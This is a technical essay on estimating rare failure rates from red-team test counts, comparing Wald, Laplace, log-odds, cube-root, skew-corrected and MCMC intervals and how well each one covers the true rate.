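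The zero-width interval is misleading when comparing models. When neither of the two models that Reichherzer and colleagues compared fails in 2,000 samples, the Wald interval for the difference between their failure rates is 0% ± 0%. Taken literally, this rules out any effect of the extra security training, but the larger samples showed that the training had made failures rarer.

The Jeffreys prior removes the peak altogether. Its log posterior after a clean test is

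−½ · log p + (n − ½) · log(1 − p)

which rises to infinity as p approaches zero. An optimizer looking for the maximum moves toward zero without ever arriving, and close to zero the curve bends upward, so the formula for s² gives a negative variance. With three failures in 100 a peak exists, at 2.5%, and the Laplace interval is −0.6% to 5.6%. The exact Jeffreys interval is 0.85% to 7.8%, so the prior that helps in some coverage comparisons does nothing for the Gaussian.

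A prior that pushes the peak away from zero can hide the problem. Laplace with a Beta(3, 3) prior gives the same interval as adding two failures and two successful defences to the data and applying the Wald formula. This is the Agresti-Coull interval, which *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends for more than 40 trials because it is simple and performs well. For 0 failures in 100 trials, its upper end is 4.6%, while the exact posterior under the same prior has an upper end of 6.7%. Few red-teamers believe in this prior, which centres on a 50% failure rate. It makes the interval too high, but the Gaussian approximation makes it too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

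### Accuracy grows with failures

In the table, the number of attempts is fixed at 10,000 and the number of failures varies. Both upper ends come from two-sided 95% intervals under a uniform prior. If the Gaussian approximation were exact, the last column would be 2.5% in every row.

| Failures in 10,000 | Laplace upper end | Exact upper end | Laplace too low by | Exact posterior above the Laplace upper end |
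|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030% | 0.056% | 47% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.064% | 0.088% | 27% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 0.162% | 0.184% | 12% | 7.1% |
| 30 | 0.407% | 0.428% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.195% | 1.215% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

The upper end of the Laplace interval is 25% too low for 3 failures in 100 attempts and 27% too low for 3 in 10,000. The extra 9,900 attempts make the interval a hundred times narrower, but its relative error stays about the same.

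The Gaussian approximation is also inaccurate for one-sided bounds, which testers often prefer when failures are rare. For 3 failures in 100, its 95% upper bound is 5.8%, while the exact bound is 7.5%. About 16% of the exact posterior probability lies above the Gaussian bound. Brown and colleagues note that the discreteness of counts causes more coverage error than skewness in two-sided intervals, but that skewness can be the larger cause in one-sided intervals.

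A Laplace approximation can be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. Statisticians also use it to compute the area under the unnormalized posterior, which they need to compare models. In *On the Tightness of the Laplace Approximation for Statistical Inference*, Bilodeau, Tang and Stringer (2022) study a single rate with a uniform prior. They prove that the relative error in this area shrinks no faster than 1/n when the true rate is between 25% and 75%. Their error formula contains the term 1/(12n·p̂(1 − p̂)), which is close to 1/(12k) for rare failures, so this term too depends more on the number of failures than on the number of attempts.

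Yet the approximate area is accurate even for small counts. For 3 failures in 100, the Laplace value is within 2% of the exact area, while the upper end of the interval is off by 25%. The cubic term adds to the density on the right of the peak and subtracts from it on the left. These errors mostly cancel in the total area, but they don't cancel at the ends of an interval, because each end lies on only one side of the peak. A red team that checks its approximation by comparing areas could therefore trust a badly misplaced interval.

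### Coverage of the Wald interval

If the true failure rate is 1% and each test consists of 100 attempts, a test with no failures gives a zero-width Laplace interval at 0%, which excludes the true rate. The interval contains 1% when there are one to five failures and lies entirely above 1% when there are six or more. Coverage is therefore the probability of one to five failures, about 63%. The exact interval under the same uniform prior has 92% coverage.

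Nearly all the misses come from tests with no observed failures, for which the reported failure rate is exactly zero. These misses understate the risk, whereas the exact interval's misses at this rate overstate it.

Using the curvature at zero instead would give 99.9% coverage at the same true rate, even though this choice makes the worse of the two errors in width. Coverage is high because the interval extends up to 20% and so contains almost any rate a red team is likely to encounter.

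When failures are rare and a test expects fewer than about three of them, the Wald interval contains the true rate almost whenever the test finds any failure at all. Coverage is then close to

1 − e^(−np)

At n = 100, this gives 39% for a true rate of 0.5% and 9.5% for a true rate of 0.1%. For any fixed number of attempts, coverage approaches zero as the true rate approaches zero. Brown and colleagues state this result for the interval in general.

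Coverage improves unevenly as the test grows, with sudden drops along the way. Brown and colleagues computed it exactly for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs to 94.5% at 591 attempts, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 attempts and falls to 85.2% at 954. Further drops follow at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 attempts, each smaller than the last.

Tests with exactly one failure cause the first drop. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/n, which is just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 attempts and just below it at 592. About 15% of tests find exactly one failure, and at 592 attempts all of their intervals miss the true rate. Tests with two failures cause the drop at 954 attempts in the same way.

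Textbooks give rules of thumb to guard against this, and Brown and colleagues collected six versions from 11 popular texts. Under a common one, the interval is acceptable when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to about 87% under that rule however large n becomes, and to about 93% if the threshold is 10. The tester also cannot check the rule, because p is unknown.

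Other versions use the observed rate in place of p. Brown and colleagues reject those too, because a condition on the observed data does not guarantee coverage. That objection is fair for a frequentist guarantee, but it does not apply to whether a Gaussian fits a particular posterior. That fit depends on the observed data, so the number of observed failures is the right thing to check.

### A simulation with uniformly drawn rates

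In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the Wald interval on simulated language-model evaluations. They derive it from the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations are approximately Gaussian. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They computed intervals for all 80,000 datasets by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

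The Wald interval and the bootstrap both had coverage well below the stated level in small datasets. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level at every dataset size. Bowyer and colleagues also show the problem on real data from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where the Wald intervals extended past 0 or 1 for some models and had zero width for others.

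The simulation drew its true rates from the prior used in the analysis, so the Bayesian interval was certain to do well, and the result confirms that the code works.

Most of the Wald interval's trouble with rare failures does not show up when true failure rates are drawn uniformly, because only about one draw in a hundred falls below 1% and one in a thousand below 0.1%. Zero-width intervals, which occur at counts of 0 and n, make up 2/(n + 1) of tests under these draws, or half of the tests with 3 questions and 2% of those with 100. At a true failure rate of 1%, however, 37% of tests with 100 attempts produce a zero-width interval.

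Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true rates, as well as fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. By symmetry, the 95% success rate is equivalent to a 5% failure rate, which produces an average of five failures in 100 attempts, many more than a red team expects from a well-defended model. They ran a separate simulation for grouped questions.

The advice to avoid CLT-based intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points suits benchmarks on which models often succeed and often fail, but it is too lenient for rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 5,000 attempts produces 0.5 failures on average, and the Wald interval covers the true rate 39% of the time.

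### What the large-sample theorem requires

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem is the usual justification for the Laplace approximation. Suppose the true failure rate p* is strictly between 0 and 1, the prior is smooth and positive near it, and attempts are independent. As n grows, the posterior distribution of √n · (p − k/n) then approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and variance p*(1 − p*). The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, goes to zero. The Gaussian therefore eventually gives every interval nearly the same probability as the posterior does. The influence of the prior also disappears.

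The theorem applies to a failure rate of one in 10,000 because that rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, but it doesn't specify how many attempts are enough. Based on the table above, a reasonably accurate upper end of the interval requires around 30 to 100 failures, or 300,000 to a million attempts at that rate.

If the true rate is exactly zero, the theorem does not apply. *The Bernstein-von Mises Theorem and Nonregular Models* (Bochkina and Green, 2014) derives the result that replaces it. Their motivating problem was a medical scan that estimates the concentration of a radioactive tracer at each point of the body. The concentration can be zero but not negative, so some of the unknowns may lie on the edge of their range.

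Bochkina and Green show that at such an edge the log-likelihood can have a slope that does not vanish as data accumulate. The leading term of the expansion is then linear, so the likelihood is approximately an exponential curve rather than a bell curve. If the prior density is proportional to p^(α − 1) near zero and the true rate is zero, the posterior of n·p approaches a Gamma distribution with shape α, where α is 1 for the uniform prior and 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior.

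This limit differs from the Gaussian one in shape and in how fast the posterior narrows, which is in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The prior also keeps its influence however long the test runs, because the limit depends on α. In a closely related model of counts, lowering α from 1/2 to 0.05 cuts the 95% upper bound from 1.92/n to 0.27/n. Bochkina and Green regard the lack of any floor on such bounds as a puzzle for the theory of efficient estimation. It is also a reason for a safety claim to state the prior next to the bound.

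The theorem also covers several rates at once. If a red team tries many attack methods and some can never succeed, the posterior approaches a product of independent parts, Gaussian for the methods that sometimes work and Gamma for the ones that never do. A single Gaussian for all the rates approximates the second group poorly no matter how much data the team collects.

No finite number of attempts can establish that a rate is exactly zero. For small positive rates, the Gamma distribution with shape k + a from the first section describes the cases between those covered by the two theorems. It matches Bochkina and Green's limit when there are no failures and becomes more Gaussian as failures accumulate.

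### Error bounds an analyst can compute

Kasprzak and colleagues provide upper bounds on the Laplace approximation's error for a given dataset, which limit theorems do not. An analyst can compute these bounds without knowing the true parameter. One is on the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation, and others are on the errors in the mean and the covariance.

The total variation bound gives a guarantee for credible sets. If the bound is 1%, a region centred on the peak that holds 96% of the Gaussian holds at least 95% of the exact posterior. The guarantee requires a slightly larger region than the one that holds 95% of the Gaussian.

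The premises are close to those of the derivation above. The likelihood and the posterior must each have a single highest point, with a bounded third derivative in a neighbourhood around it, and the likelihood must be clearly lower outside that neighbourhood. The curvature at the highest point must also be large enough compared with the third derivative. A clean test doesn't meet these conditions, because its likelihood is highest at the edge of the range, where there is no neighbourhood on one side.

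When at least one failure has been observed, the bounds exist but are loose. The leading term of the total variation bound is proportional to the third derivative divided by the 3/2 power of the curvature. For a single rare failure rate with a uniform prior, this term is at least 0.87/√k, where k is the number of failures, and again does not depend on the number of attempts. At three failures it is 50%, which is too large to be useful. It takes about 300 failures to bring it below 5%, where the bound could begin to support a 95% interval. The table suggests that the Gaussian is good enough for most purposes well before that, so a large bound is weak evidence that the approximation is bad.

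Kasprzak and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often coarse for small and moderate samples. The bounds came close to the true errors with more than about 250 observations in a one-parameter model for counts, and with more than about 10,000 in a five-parameter logistic regression. Evaluating the bounds at 51 sample sizes on a laptop took about a minute and a half for one parameter and nearly two and a half hours for nine. A hierarchical model with a separate rate for each of twelve attack methods has more than nine parameters, and several of the methods will probably have no failures.

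## Fitting the Gaussian on another scale, and correcting for skew

The Wald interval comes from fitting a Gaussian to the failure rate itself. An analyst can instead fit the Gaussian to a function of the rate, such as its logarithm, and convert the interval's endpoints back to rates. The choice of scale changes the Laplace interval but not the equal-tailed interval from the exact posterior.

### Why the scale matters

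The log-odds of a failure rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), which rise whenever p rises. After a test of 100 attempts with no failures, the posterior therefore gives a 95% probability that p lies between 0.025% and 3.6%, or equivalently that the log-odds lie between −8.3 and −3.3.

The density, however, changes shape. Vehtari (2021), in *Laplace method and Jacobian of parameter transformation*, illustrates this with a uniform distribution cut into slices of 5% probability each. On the log-odds scale, the slice from 5% to 10% runs from −2.94 to −2.20, and the slice from 50% to 55% runs from 0 to 0.20. Since the first slice is almost four times as wide and holds the same probability, its density must be almost four times lower. The factor that makes this adjustment is the Jacobian, which for log-odds is p(1 − p):

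density of the log-odds = density of p × p(1 − p)

Multiplying by p(1 − p) moves the curve's peak and changes the curvature there. The Laplace approximation uses only the peak's location and curvature, so it produces a different Gaussian. *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (MacKay, 1998) showed that fitting on another scale can improve the approximation for models whose parameters are probabilities. *Deterministic approximations*, a chapter of course notes, advises fitting on the scale where the log-likelihood is closest to quadratic and then transforming back.

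Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, automatically works with log-odds for any parameter restricted to the range from 0 to 1. Its Laplace method fits the Gaussian on that scale, draws samples from it and converts them back to probabilities, so no sample can be negative. By default, the Laplace method includes the Jacobian, while Stan's optimizer leaves it out in order to find the peak on the original scale.

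Vehtari warns against building a Gaussian on the log-odds scale without the Jacobian, as an option in the R package rstanarm used to do. His example has 9 successes and 1 failure, with a uniform prior. The exact posterior median of the failure rate is 14.8%. The Gaussian with the Jacobian puts it at 16.7%, and the one without puts it at 10%.

Leaving out the Jacobian can be hard to notice from the ends of the interval. For 3 failures in 100 attempts, the log-odds Gaussian gives 1.5% to 10.0% with the Jacobian and 1.0% to 8.9% without it, while the exact interval is 1.1% to 8.4%. The wrong version happens to be closer because omitting p(1 − p) has the same effect as subtracting one failure and one successful defence from the posterior, which lowers an interval that was too high on this scale. With no failures, the curve without the Jacobian keeps rising as the log-odds fall, so it has no peak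 and the optimizer drifts toward minus infinity.

### The log-odds formula

Let the posterior for p be Beta(α, β), so that a uniform prior gives α = k + 1 and β = n − k + 1. Multiplying by the Jacobian raises both exponents in its density by one, so the log density on the log-odds scale is

α · log p + β · log(1 − p)

plus a constant. A small step in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times that step, so the slope of this curve is α(1 − p) − βp. It equals zero at p = α/(α + β), which is the mean of the Beta distribution. The second derivative there is −αβ/(α + β). The Laplace approximation for the log-odds therefore has

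mean log(α/β) and variance 1/α + 1/β

Since α and β are always positive, this Gaussian always exists, even after a test with no failures.

The same step works for more than two outcomes, for instance when a judge sorts responses into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. The Beta distribution becomes a Dirichlet, and the log-odds become the inputs of a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. *Kernel Topic Models* (2011) derives the corresponding Gaussian and calls the conversion the Laplace Bridge. *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020) applies it to neural-network classifiers, and *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models* (2021) gives another derivation.

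For 0 failures in 100 attempts, the posterior is Beta(1, 101). On the log-odds scale, the fitted Gaussian has mean log(1/101) = −4.62 and standard deviation 1.005. Converted back to a failure rate, its 95% interval is 0.14% to 6.6%, compared with an exact interval of 0.025% to 3.6%. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.9%, compared with an exact bound of 2.9%.

Both ends of the interval are now too high. A correct interval would leave 2.5% of the exact posterior on each side, but about 13% lies below 0.14% and only 0.1% lies above 6.6%.

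The log-odds Gaussian's upper bound is too high, so a tester who uses it needs about 5,200 clean attempts to bring the bound down to one in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 with the exact calculation.

The lower end of the log-odds interval is a bigger problem. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, no test of 100 attempts can produce an interval that contains it, because the lowest possible interval starts at 0.14%. The exact intervals contain it in about 90% of tests.

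The log-odds Gaussian can also hide the difference between priors. After 100 attempts with no failures, the exact upper bound is 2.9% under the uniform prior and 1.9% under the Jeffreys prior, but the Gaussian gives 4.9% for both. A smaller α lowers the Gaussian's center and increases its standard deviation, and these two changes happen to cancel at the upper bound.

With an informative prior, the log-odds Gaussian can give an absurdly high upper bound. Winkler and colleagues' prior for the contrast agent, Beta(0.042, 27.96), gave an exact upper bound of 0.11% after 167 patients without a reaction, while the log-odds Gaussian gives 40%. Most of the exact posterior's weight lies on extremely small rates, so on this scale it has a long tail toward minus infinity. The Gaussian is symmetric, so it extends just as far toward high rates.

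### A scale between the two

The failure-rate scale puts the upper end too low and the log-odds scale puts it too high, which suggests looking for something in between. For rare failures, the posterior density of λ = np is close to the Gamma form from the first section, λ^(α − 1) · e^(−λ). Consider fitting the Gaussian to a power of it, λ^t. After multiplying by the Jacobian, the log density is

(α − t) · log λ − λ

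which has its peak at λ = α − t. The first term that the Gaussian ignores is the cubic one. If distance from the peak is measured in standard deviations z on the new scale, that term is

(3t − 1)/(6√(α − t)) · z³

At t = 1, the failure-rate scale, this term is positive and matches the cubic term z³/(3√k) found earlier for the uniform prior. As t approaches zero, the power behaves like a logarithm, which is almost the same as the log-odds for small rates, and the term approaches −z³/(6√α), about half as large and with the opposite sign. The term is zero at t = 1/3.

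On the cube-root scale, write y for the cube root of λ. Since λ = y³, the Jacobian is 3y², and the log density becomes

(3α − 1) · log y − y³

The slope, (3α − 1)/y − 3y², is zero where y³ = α − 1/3. The second derivative there is −9y. The Gaussian for the cube root of np therefore has

mean m = (α − 1/3)^(1/3) and variance 1/(9m)

For a clean test with a uniform prior, α = 1, the mean is 0.874 and the standard deviation 0.357. The 95% upper bound on y is 0.874 + 1.645 × 0.357 = 1.460, and its cube is 3.11. So the bound on the failure rate is about 3.1/n, compared with the exact 3.0/n.

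The table gives 95% upper bounds on the expected number of failures, np, for a uniform prior and a large number of attempts, n. Dividing these bounds by n gives bounds on the failure rate.

| Failures seen | Exact | Gaussian on the failure-rate scale | Gaussian on the log-odds scale | Gaussian on the cube-root scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | not usable | 5.18 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.64 | 6.40 | 4.82 |
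| 3 | 7.75 | 5.85 | 9.10 | 7.80 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 15.20 | 18.06 | 16.99 |
| 30 | 40.69 | 39.01 | 41.65 | 40.71 |

On the cube-root scale, the bound is within 4% of the exact value even with no failures, and within 1% with three or more. On the log-odds scale, the bound is within 5% only with more than ten failures.

The cube-root scale still approximates the lower end of a two-sided interval poorly. After a test with no failures, it gives an interval of 0.005/n to 3.9/n, while the exact one is 0.025/n to 3.7/n. Whether the scale can be used also depends on the prior, because the posterior has a peak on it only if α is greater than 1/3. After zero failures, this holds for the Jeffreys prior but not for the contrast-agent prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the cube-root upper bound is 2.14/n, about 12% above the exact 1.92/n.

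### Many parameters at once

For a single rate, this is unnecessary because the exact quantiles are available. The cube root doesn't carry over well to models that have no exact answer, where it would be more useful.

The hierarchical model of twelve attack methods has 14 parameters, with one rate for each method, one parameter for the typical rate and one for the spread between methods. Each cubic term can involve up to three different parameters, so there are 560 distinct cubic coefficients. Transforming each parameter separately provides only a few adjustable numbers per parameter, far too few to remove all 560.

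The remaining terms matter because the parameters depend on one another. If the spread between methods is small, every method's rate must lie close to the typical rate, but if the spread is large, a method with no failures could have a rate almost anywhere near zero. The width of the posterior for one rate therefore changes with the spread. A single Gaussian can't capture this because its width for one parameter, given the others, is the same whatever their values. Transforming each parameter separately does not remove the dependence.

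Analysts usually write such models in log-odds, with a Gaussian distribution for the differences between methods. Changing to cube roots would help with the sparse counts but make those differences harder to model. Vehtari describes another way to repair a Gaussian fit, which is to draw samples from it, weight each by the ratio of the true posterior density to the Gaussian density, and resample in proportion to the weights. This worked well in his one-parameter example, but he cautions that in general it works only when there are quite few parameters or the posterior is already very close to Gaussian on the scale used.

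With zero failures, the weights can vary widely even when there is only one parameter, because on the log-odds scale the exact posterior falls off to the left much more slowly than the Gaussian. After a large clean test with a uniform prior, a sample four standard deviations below the center gets about 146 times the weight of a sample at the center. Such samples are rare, but a single one can noticeably shift the estimate.

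### Keeping the cubic term

One can also keep the cubic term instead of looking for a scale where it vanishes. Near its peak, the posterior density is then approximately the Gaussian density times e^(cz³), where c is the cubic coefficient. This product can't be used as a density as it stands, because on one side e^(cz³) eventually grows faster than the Gaussian shrinks. Three recent methods handle this problem in different ways.

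Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, replaces e^(cz³) by 1 + cz³, the start of its series. Integrals of a Gaussian times a polynomial have closed forms, so the corrected probability below any value of a parameter has an explicit formula. With one parameter it is

Φ(z) − c · φ(z) · (z² + 2)

where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and its cumulative probability. The analyst finds the end of an interval by solving one equation. But 1 + cz³ is negative for some values of z, so the "density" can be negative too and no one can draw samples from it.

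Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023), in *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises Theorem and Skew-Modal Approximations*, avoid negative values by using

2Φ(√(π/2) · cz³)

as the multiplier. It agrees with 1 + cz³ near the peak but always stays between 0 and 2. Because cz³ changes sign with z, whatever the multiplier adds on one side of the peak it removes from the other, and the total probability remains one. They call the result the skew-modal approximation. To sample from it, the analyst draws a value from the Gaussian and then, with a probability that depends on the value, flips it to the mirror-image point across the peak.

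*Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* (2024) presents a skewness correction that works with any symmetric approximation and needs no further optimization. Franzolini and Pozza (2026), in *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density*, describe how to apply it to a Laplace fit. The analyst draws a value from the fit, then computes the posterior density, up to the same unknown constant, at that value and at its mirror image across the fit's center. The analyst keeps the value with probability equal to its density divided by the sum of the two densities, and otherwise replaces it with its mirror image. This requires only a prior and a likelihood that a computer can evaluate, with no third derivatives.

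The next table shows the results of applying the first two corrections to the running examples, with a uniform prior. "Not usable" marks cases where the peak is at the edge of the range.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 in 100 | 95% upper bound for 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.1% to 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Laplace, failure-rate scale | −0.3% to 6.3% | not usable |
| Skew-modal, failure-rate scale | 0.7% to 6.8% | not usable |
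| Katsevich, failure-rate scale | 1.3% to 7.5% | not usable |
| Laplace, log-odds scale | 1.5% to 10.0% | 4.9% |
| Skew-modal, log-odds scale | 1.3% to 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Katsevich, log-odds scale | 1.2% to 8.0% | 2.5% |

The corrections help everywhere, but much more on the log-odds scale, where there is less skew to correct. On the failure-rate scale, the skew-modal upper end only moves from 6.3% to 6.8%, which is close to the largest shift possible. Flipping samples across the peak can at most double the Gaussian density on one side, so the upper end of a 95% interval can be at most 2.24 standard deviations above the peak, compared with 1.96 without the correction. About 8% of the exact posterior still lies above 6.8%.

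The same limit applies to the lower end of the interval on the log-odds scale. After 100 attempts with no failures, no correction based on flipping can bring the lower end below 0.104%, so a true failure rate of 0.1% stays outside every interval, as it did before the correction.

Katsevich's correction has no such limit, but it corrects too far for the clean test. Its upper bound of 2.5% is below the exact one, which is dangerous because it understates how high the failure rate could be. Its density is also negative for failure rates above 5.8%.

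### How much accuracy the corrections add

In regular models with a fixed number of parameters, the total variation distance between the posterior and the Laplace approximation shrinks like 1/√n. Durante and colleagues prove that the distance for the skew-modal approximation shrinks like 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Katsevich also proves the 1/n rate for her correction, and her error bounds grow with the number of parameters d like d²/n, compared with d³/n for the skew-modal approximation. She also shows that d² must in general be much smaller than n for the uncorrected Gaussian to be accurate.

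Durante and colleagues tested their theory on exponentially distributed data, such as waiting times. With their prior, the posterior for the rate after n observations is a Gamma distribution with shape n + 1. The posterior for a rare failure rate after n failures, with a uniform prior, is the same curve except for its horizontal scale, so we can read the experiment as a test on 10 to 1,500 failures. Over 50 simulated datasets, the average distance from the exact posterior at 10 observations was about 0.19 for the Gaussian and 0.08 for the skewed version. The Gaussian needed 55 observations to match the skewed version's accuracy at 10, and 2,470 to match its accuracy at 100.

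These figures are for a version centered using the true rate, which a tester doesn't know. The skew-modal approximation centers on the posterior's peak instead, and Durante and colleagues prove the same rate of improvement for it. However, the experiment leaves out the small failure counts for which red-teamers would most want a correction. It starts at the equivalent of ten failures, where the cube-root bound for a single rate is already within 0.2% of the exact one.

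Franzolini and Pozza tried the mirror-image correction on a much harder problem, a Dirichlet process mixture, which describes a set of measurements as a blend of bell curves without fixing their number in advance. Its posterior can have several peaks, which is bad for any method built around one of them. They converted the parameters that determine the curves' weights to log-odds, including the Jacobian, and compared the results with a long run of a slice sampler, a type of MCMC.

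They simulated data from four distributions at eight sample sizes between 20 and 2,000. In all 32 datasets, the correction brought the Laplace density estimate closer to the slice sampler's, reducing the discrepancy by between 8% and 67%. Neither the corrected nor the uncorrected estimate was consistently closer to the true density. At 2,000 observations, the plain Laplace approximation took about 1.5 seconds, the corrected one about 16 and the slice sampler between 81 and 118.

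This is good evidence that the correction brings a Laplace fit closer to the posterior with a moderate amount of computation. It is weaker evidence for rare failures, because a density estimate adds up contributions from many parameters, and misplacing the upper end of the interval for one very small weight would barely change the total.

### No guarantee after a clean test

Each of the 1/n results assumes that the posterior narrows around a point inside the parameter's range as data accumulate. Durante and colleagues require the true value to lie strictly inside that range. A true failure rate of exactly zero is at the edge of the range on the failure-rate scale, and on the log-odds scale it corresponds to minus infinity, which isn't a possible value.

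If the true rate is positive but small, the theorems apply, but like the Bernstein-von Mises theorem they don't guarantee accuracy after a test with no failures. On the log-odds scale with a uniform prior, the Gaussian's standard deviation after such a test is 1.005 for 100 attempts and 1.00005 for 10,000. More attempts without a failure move both the Gaussian and the posterior to the left without making either noticeably narrower, so the relative error in the upper bound never goes away, with or without the correction.

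Katsevich analyzes a case close to red-teaming, in which each observation falls into one of several categories and the prior is flat. She works on the probability scale and requires at least one observation in every category. Her bounds are informative only when d² is small compared with the count in the rarest category, which for a single failure rate is the number of failures.

Franzolini and Pozza report that, for any sample size, the mirror-image correction always gives a smaller total variation distance than the Laplace approximation it starts from. On the log-odds scale, this guarantee also covers clean tests, where the corrected upper bound for large n is about 3.1/n instead of 5.2/n. But Katsevich points out that the guarantee doesn't quantify the remaining error or extend to individual quantities such as the end of an interval.

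She also suggests that when an analyst cannot bound the remaining error, the size of her correction can still serve as a rough warning about the Gaussian. After 100 attempts with no failures, the correction cuts the upper bound from the log-odds fit from 4.9% to 2.5%. A change that large is a reason to distrust both numbers and compute the posterior some other way.

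## What MCMC computes, and how it can go wrong

MCMC produces a long list of possible failure rates, in which values appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The percentiles of this list give a credible interval without fitting a curve whose shape could be wrong. The interval is accurate if the list is long enough and the sampler has visited every part of the posterior that matters.

### A Metropolis step after a clean test

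The oldest MCMC method comes from a 1953 paper by Metropolis and colleagues, who used it to simulate idealized molecules (*MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, 2012). Suppose the posterior is for 0 failures in 100 attempts with a uniform prior, so its density is proportional to (1 − p)^100, and the latest value in the list is 1%. The sampler proposes a new value by adding a random amount, equally likely to be positive or negative, to 1%. It then divides the posterior density at the proposed value by the density at 1%. If the ratio is at least one, the sampler adds the proposed value to the list. Otherwise it adds the proposed value with probability equal to the ratio, and adds 1% again if the proposal is rejected.

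A proposal of 0.5% has a higher density than the current value of 1%, so the sampler always accepts it. For a proposal of 2%, the density ratio is (0.98/0.99)^100, or 0.36, so the sampler accepts it 36% of the time. A proposal of −0.3% has zero density, so the sampler always rejects it. The boundary at zero, which made the Gaussian approximation fail on the failure-rate scale, therefore causes no difficulty.

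This rule gives the right proportions because, at those proportions, equally many moves go each way between any two values. The density at 1% is 2.76 times the density at 2%, so the sampler accepts every proposal to move from 2% to 1% but only 36% of those from 1% to 2%. If it visits the neighbourhood of 1% 2.76 times as often as that of 2%, the moves in the two directions cancel and the proportions stay the same. The calculation uses only ratios of densities, so the analyst doesn't need the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one.

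### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn Sampler

Metropolis proposes random moves, and with many parameters most long moves land somewhere improbable. The sampler therefore has to take short steps, so successive draws are nearly the same. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) gives the computation needed for an independent draw with D parameters as roughly proportional to D² for Metropolis and D^(5/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the computation by about 4 for Metropolis and about 2.4 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

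Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the negative logarithm of the posterior density as the height of a landscape, with the most probable parameter values at the bottom of a valley. The sampler places an imaginary ball at the current values, gives it a random push and simulates its frictionless motion in short steps, using the slope of the landscape at each step. The ball's final position is the proposal. A Metropolis test then decides whether to accept the proposal by comparing the ball's total energy at the start and the end. An exact simulation would conserve energy and every proposal would be accepted, so rejections come only from the error introduced by finite steps.

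The slope also shows how the method reproduces skew. After 0 failures in 100 attempts with a uniform prior, the slope of the log posterior on the log-odds scale is 1 − 102p, where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 5%, the slope is −4.1, which pushes the ball back toward lower rates. At 0.01%, which is much farther from the peak on this scale, the slope is only +0.99. The fitted Gaussian would have slopes of about −1.7 and +4.6 at those two points. The ball can therefore travel much farther toward low rates than toward high ones, so the draws have the same long left tail as the posterior.

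The user must choose the size and number of steps. Steps that are too long cause rejections, too few steps bring back the random wandering, and too many let the ball loop back toward its starting point. Hoffman and Gelman's No-U-Turn Sampler sets the number of steps automatically. It extends the path by 1 step, then 2, then 4, each time choosing at random whether to go forward or backward in simulated time, until the path starts to double back on itself. It then picks the next draw from points along the path. Convergence to the right distribution would not be guaranteed if the sampler used the simpler rule of running forward until the ball turned around. Stan uses a modified version of this sampler by default.

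### Reading an interval from the draws

For a 95% upper bound, the analyst takes the value that 95% of the draws lie below. Converting the draws to log-odds leaves their order unchanged, so the bound does not depend on the scale. The scale affects how easily the sampler moves, but unlike with the Laplace approximation, it does not change the interval that a long run converges to.

A finite run adds random error. Since successive draws resemble each other, 4,000 of them contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this:

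ESS = N / (1 + 2 · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where N is the number of draws and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and further. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step and shrinks by that factor with each further step, 4,000 draws are worth about 210.

Let x be the value below which a share q of the posterior lies. The share of draws below x has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/ESS). Dividing by f(x), the posterior density at x, turns this error in probability into an error in the end of the interval:

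standard error = √(q(1 − q)/ESS) / f(x)

After a large test with no failures and a uniform prior, the posterior is nearly exponential, with density n · e^(−np). At the 95% upper bound of 3.0/n, the density is 0.05n. With an ESS of 1,000, the MCMC estimate of this bound has a standard error of 0.138/n, or 4.6% of the bound. The table gives the same calculation for both ends of the two-sided interval.

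| ESS | Error of 95% upper bound | Error of lower end, two-sided 95% interval | Error of upper end, two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.3% | 32% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 20% | 5.4% |
| 4,000 | 2.3% | 10% | 2.7% |

The lower end is so noisy because it is close to zero, where even a small absolute error is a large relative error. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many effective draws. At an ESS of 1,000, the upper bound of 2.9% for 0 failures in 100 would typically be off by 0.13 percentage points. That is much less than the full percentage point between the upper bounds under the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

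In more complicated models the density f is unknown. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) avoids estimating it by working out which percentiles of the draws could plausibly be the true 95th. With an ESS of 1,000, the range at 90% confidence is roughly the 94th to the 96th percentile. For 0 failures in 100 attempts, those percentiles are failure rates of about 2.7% and 3.1%.

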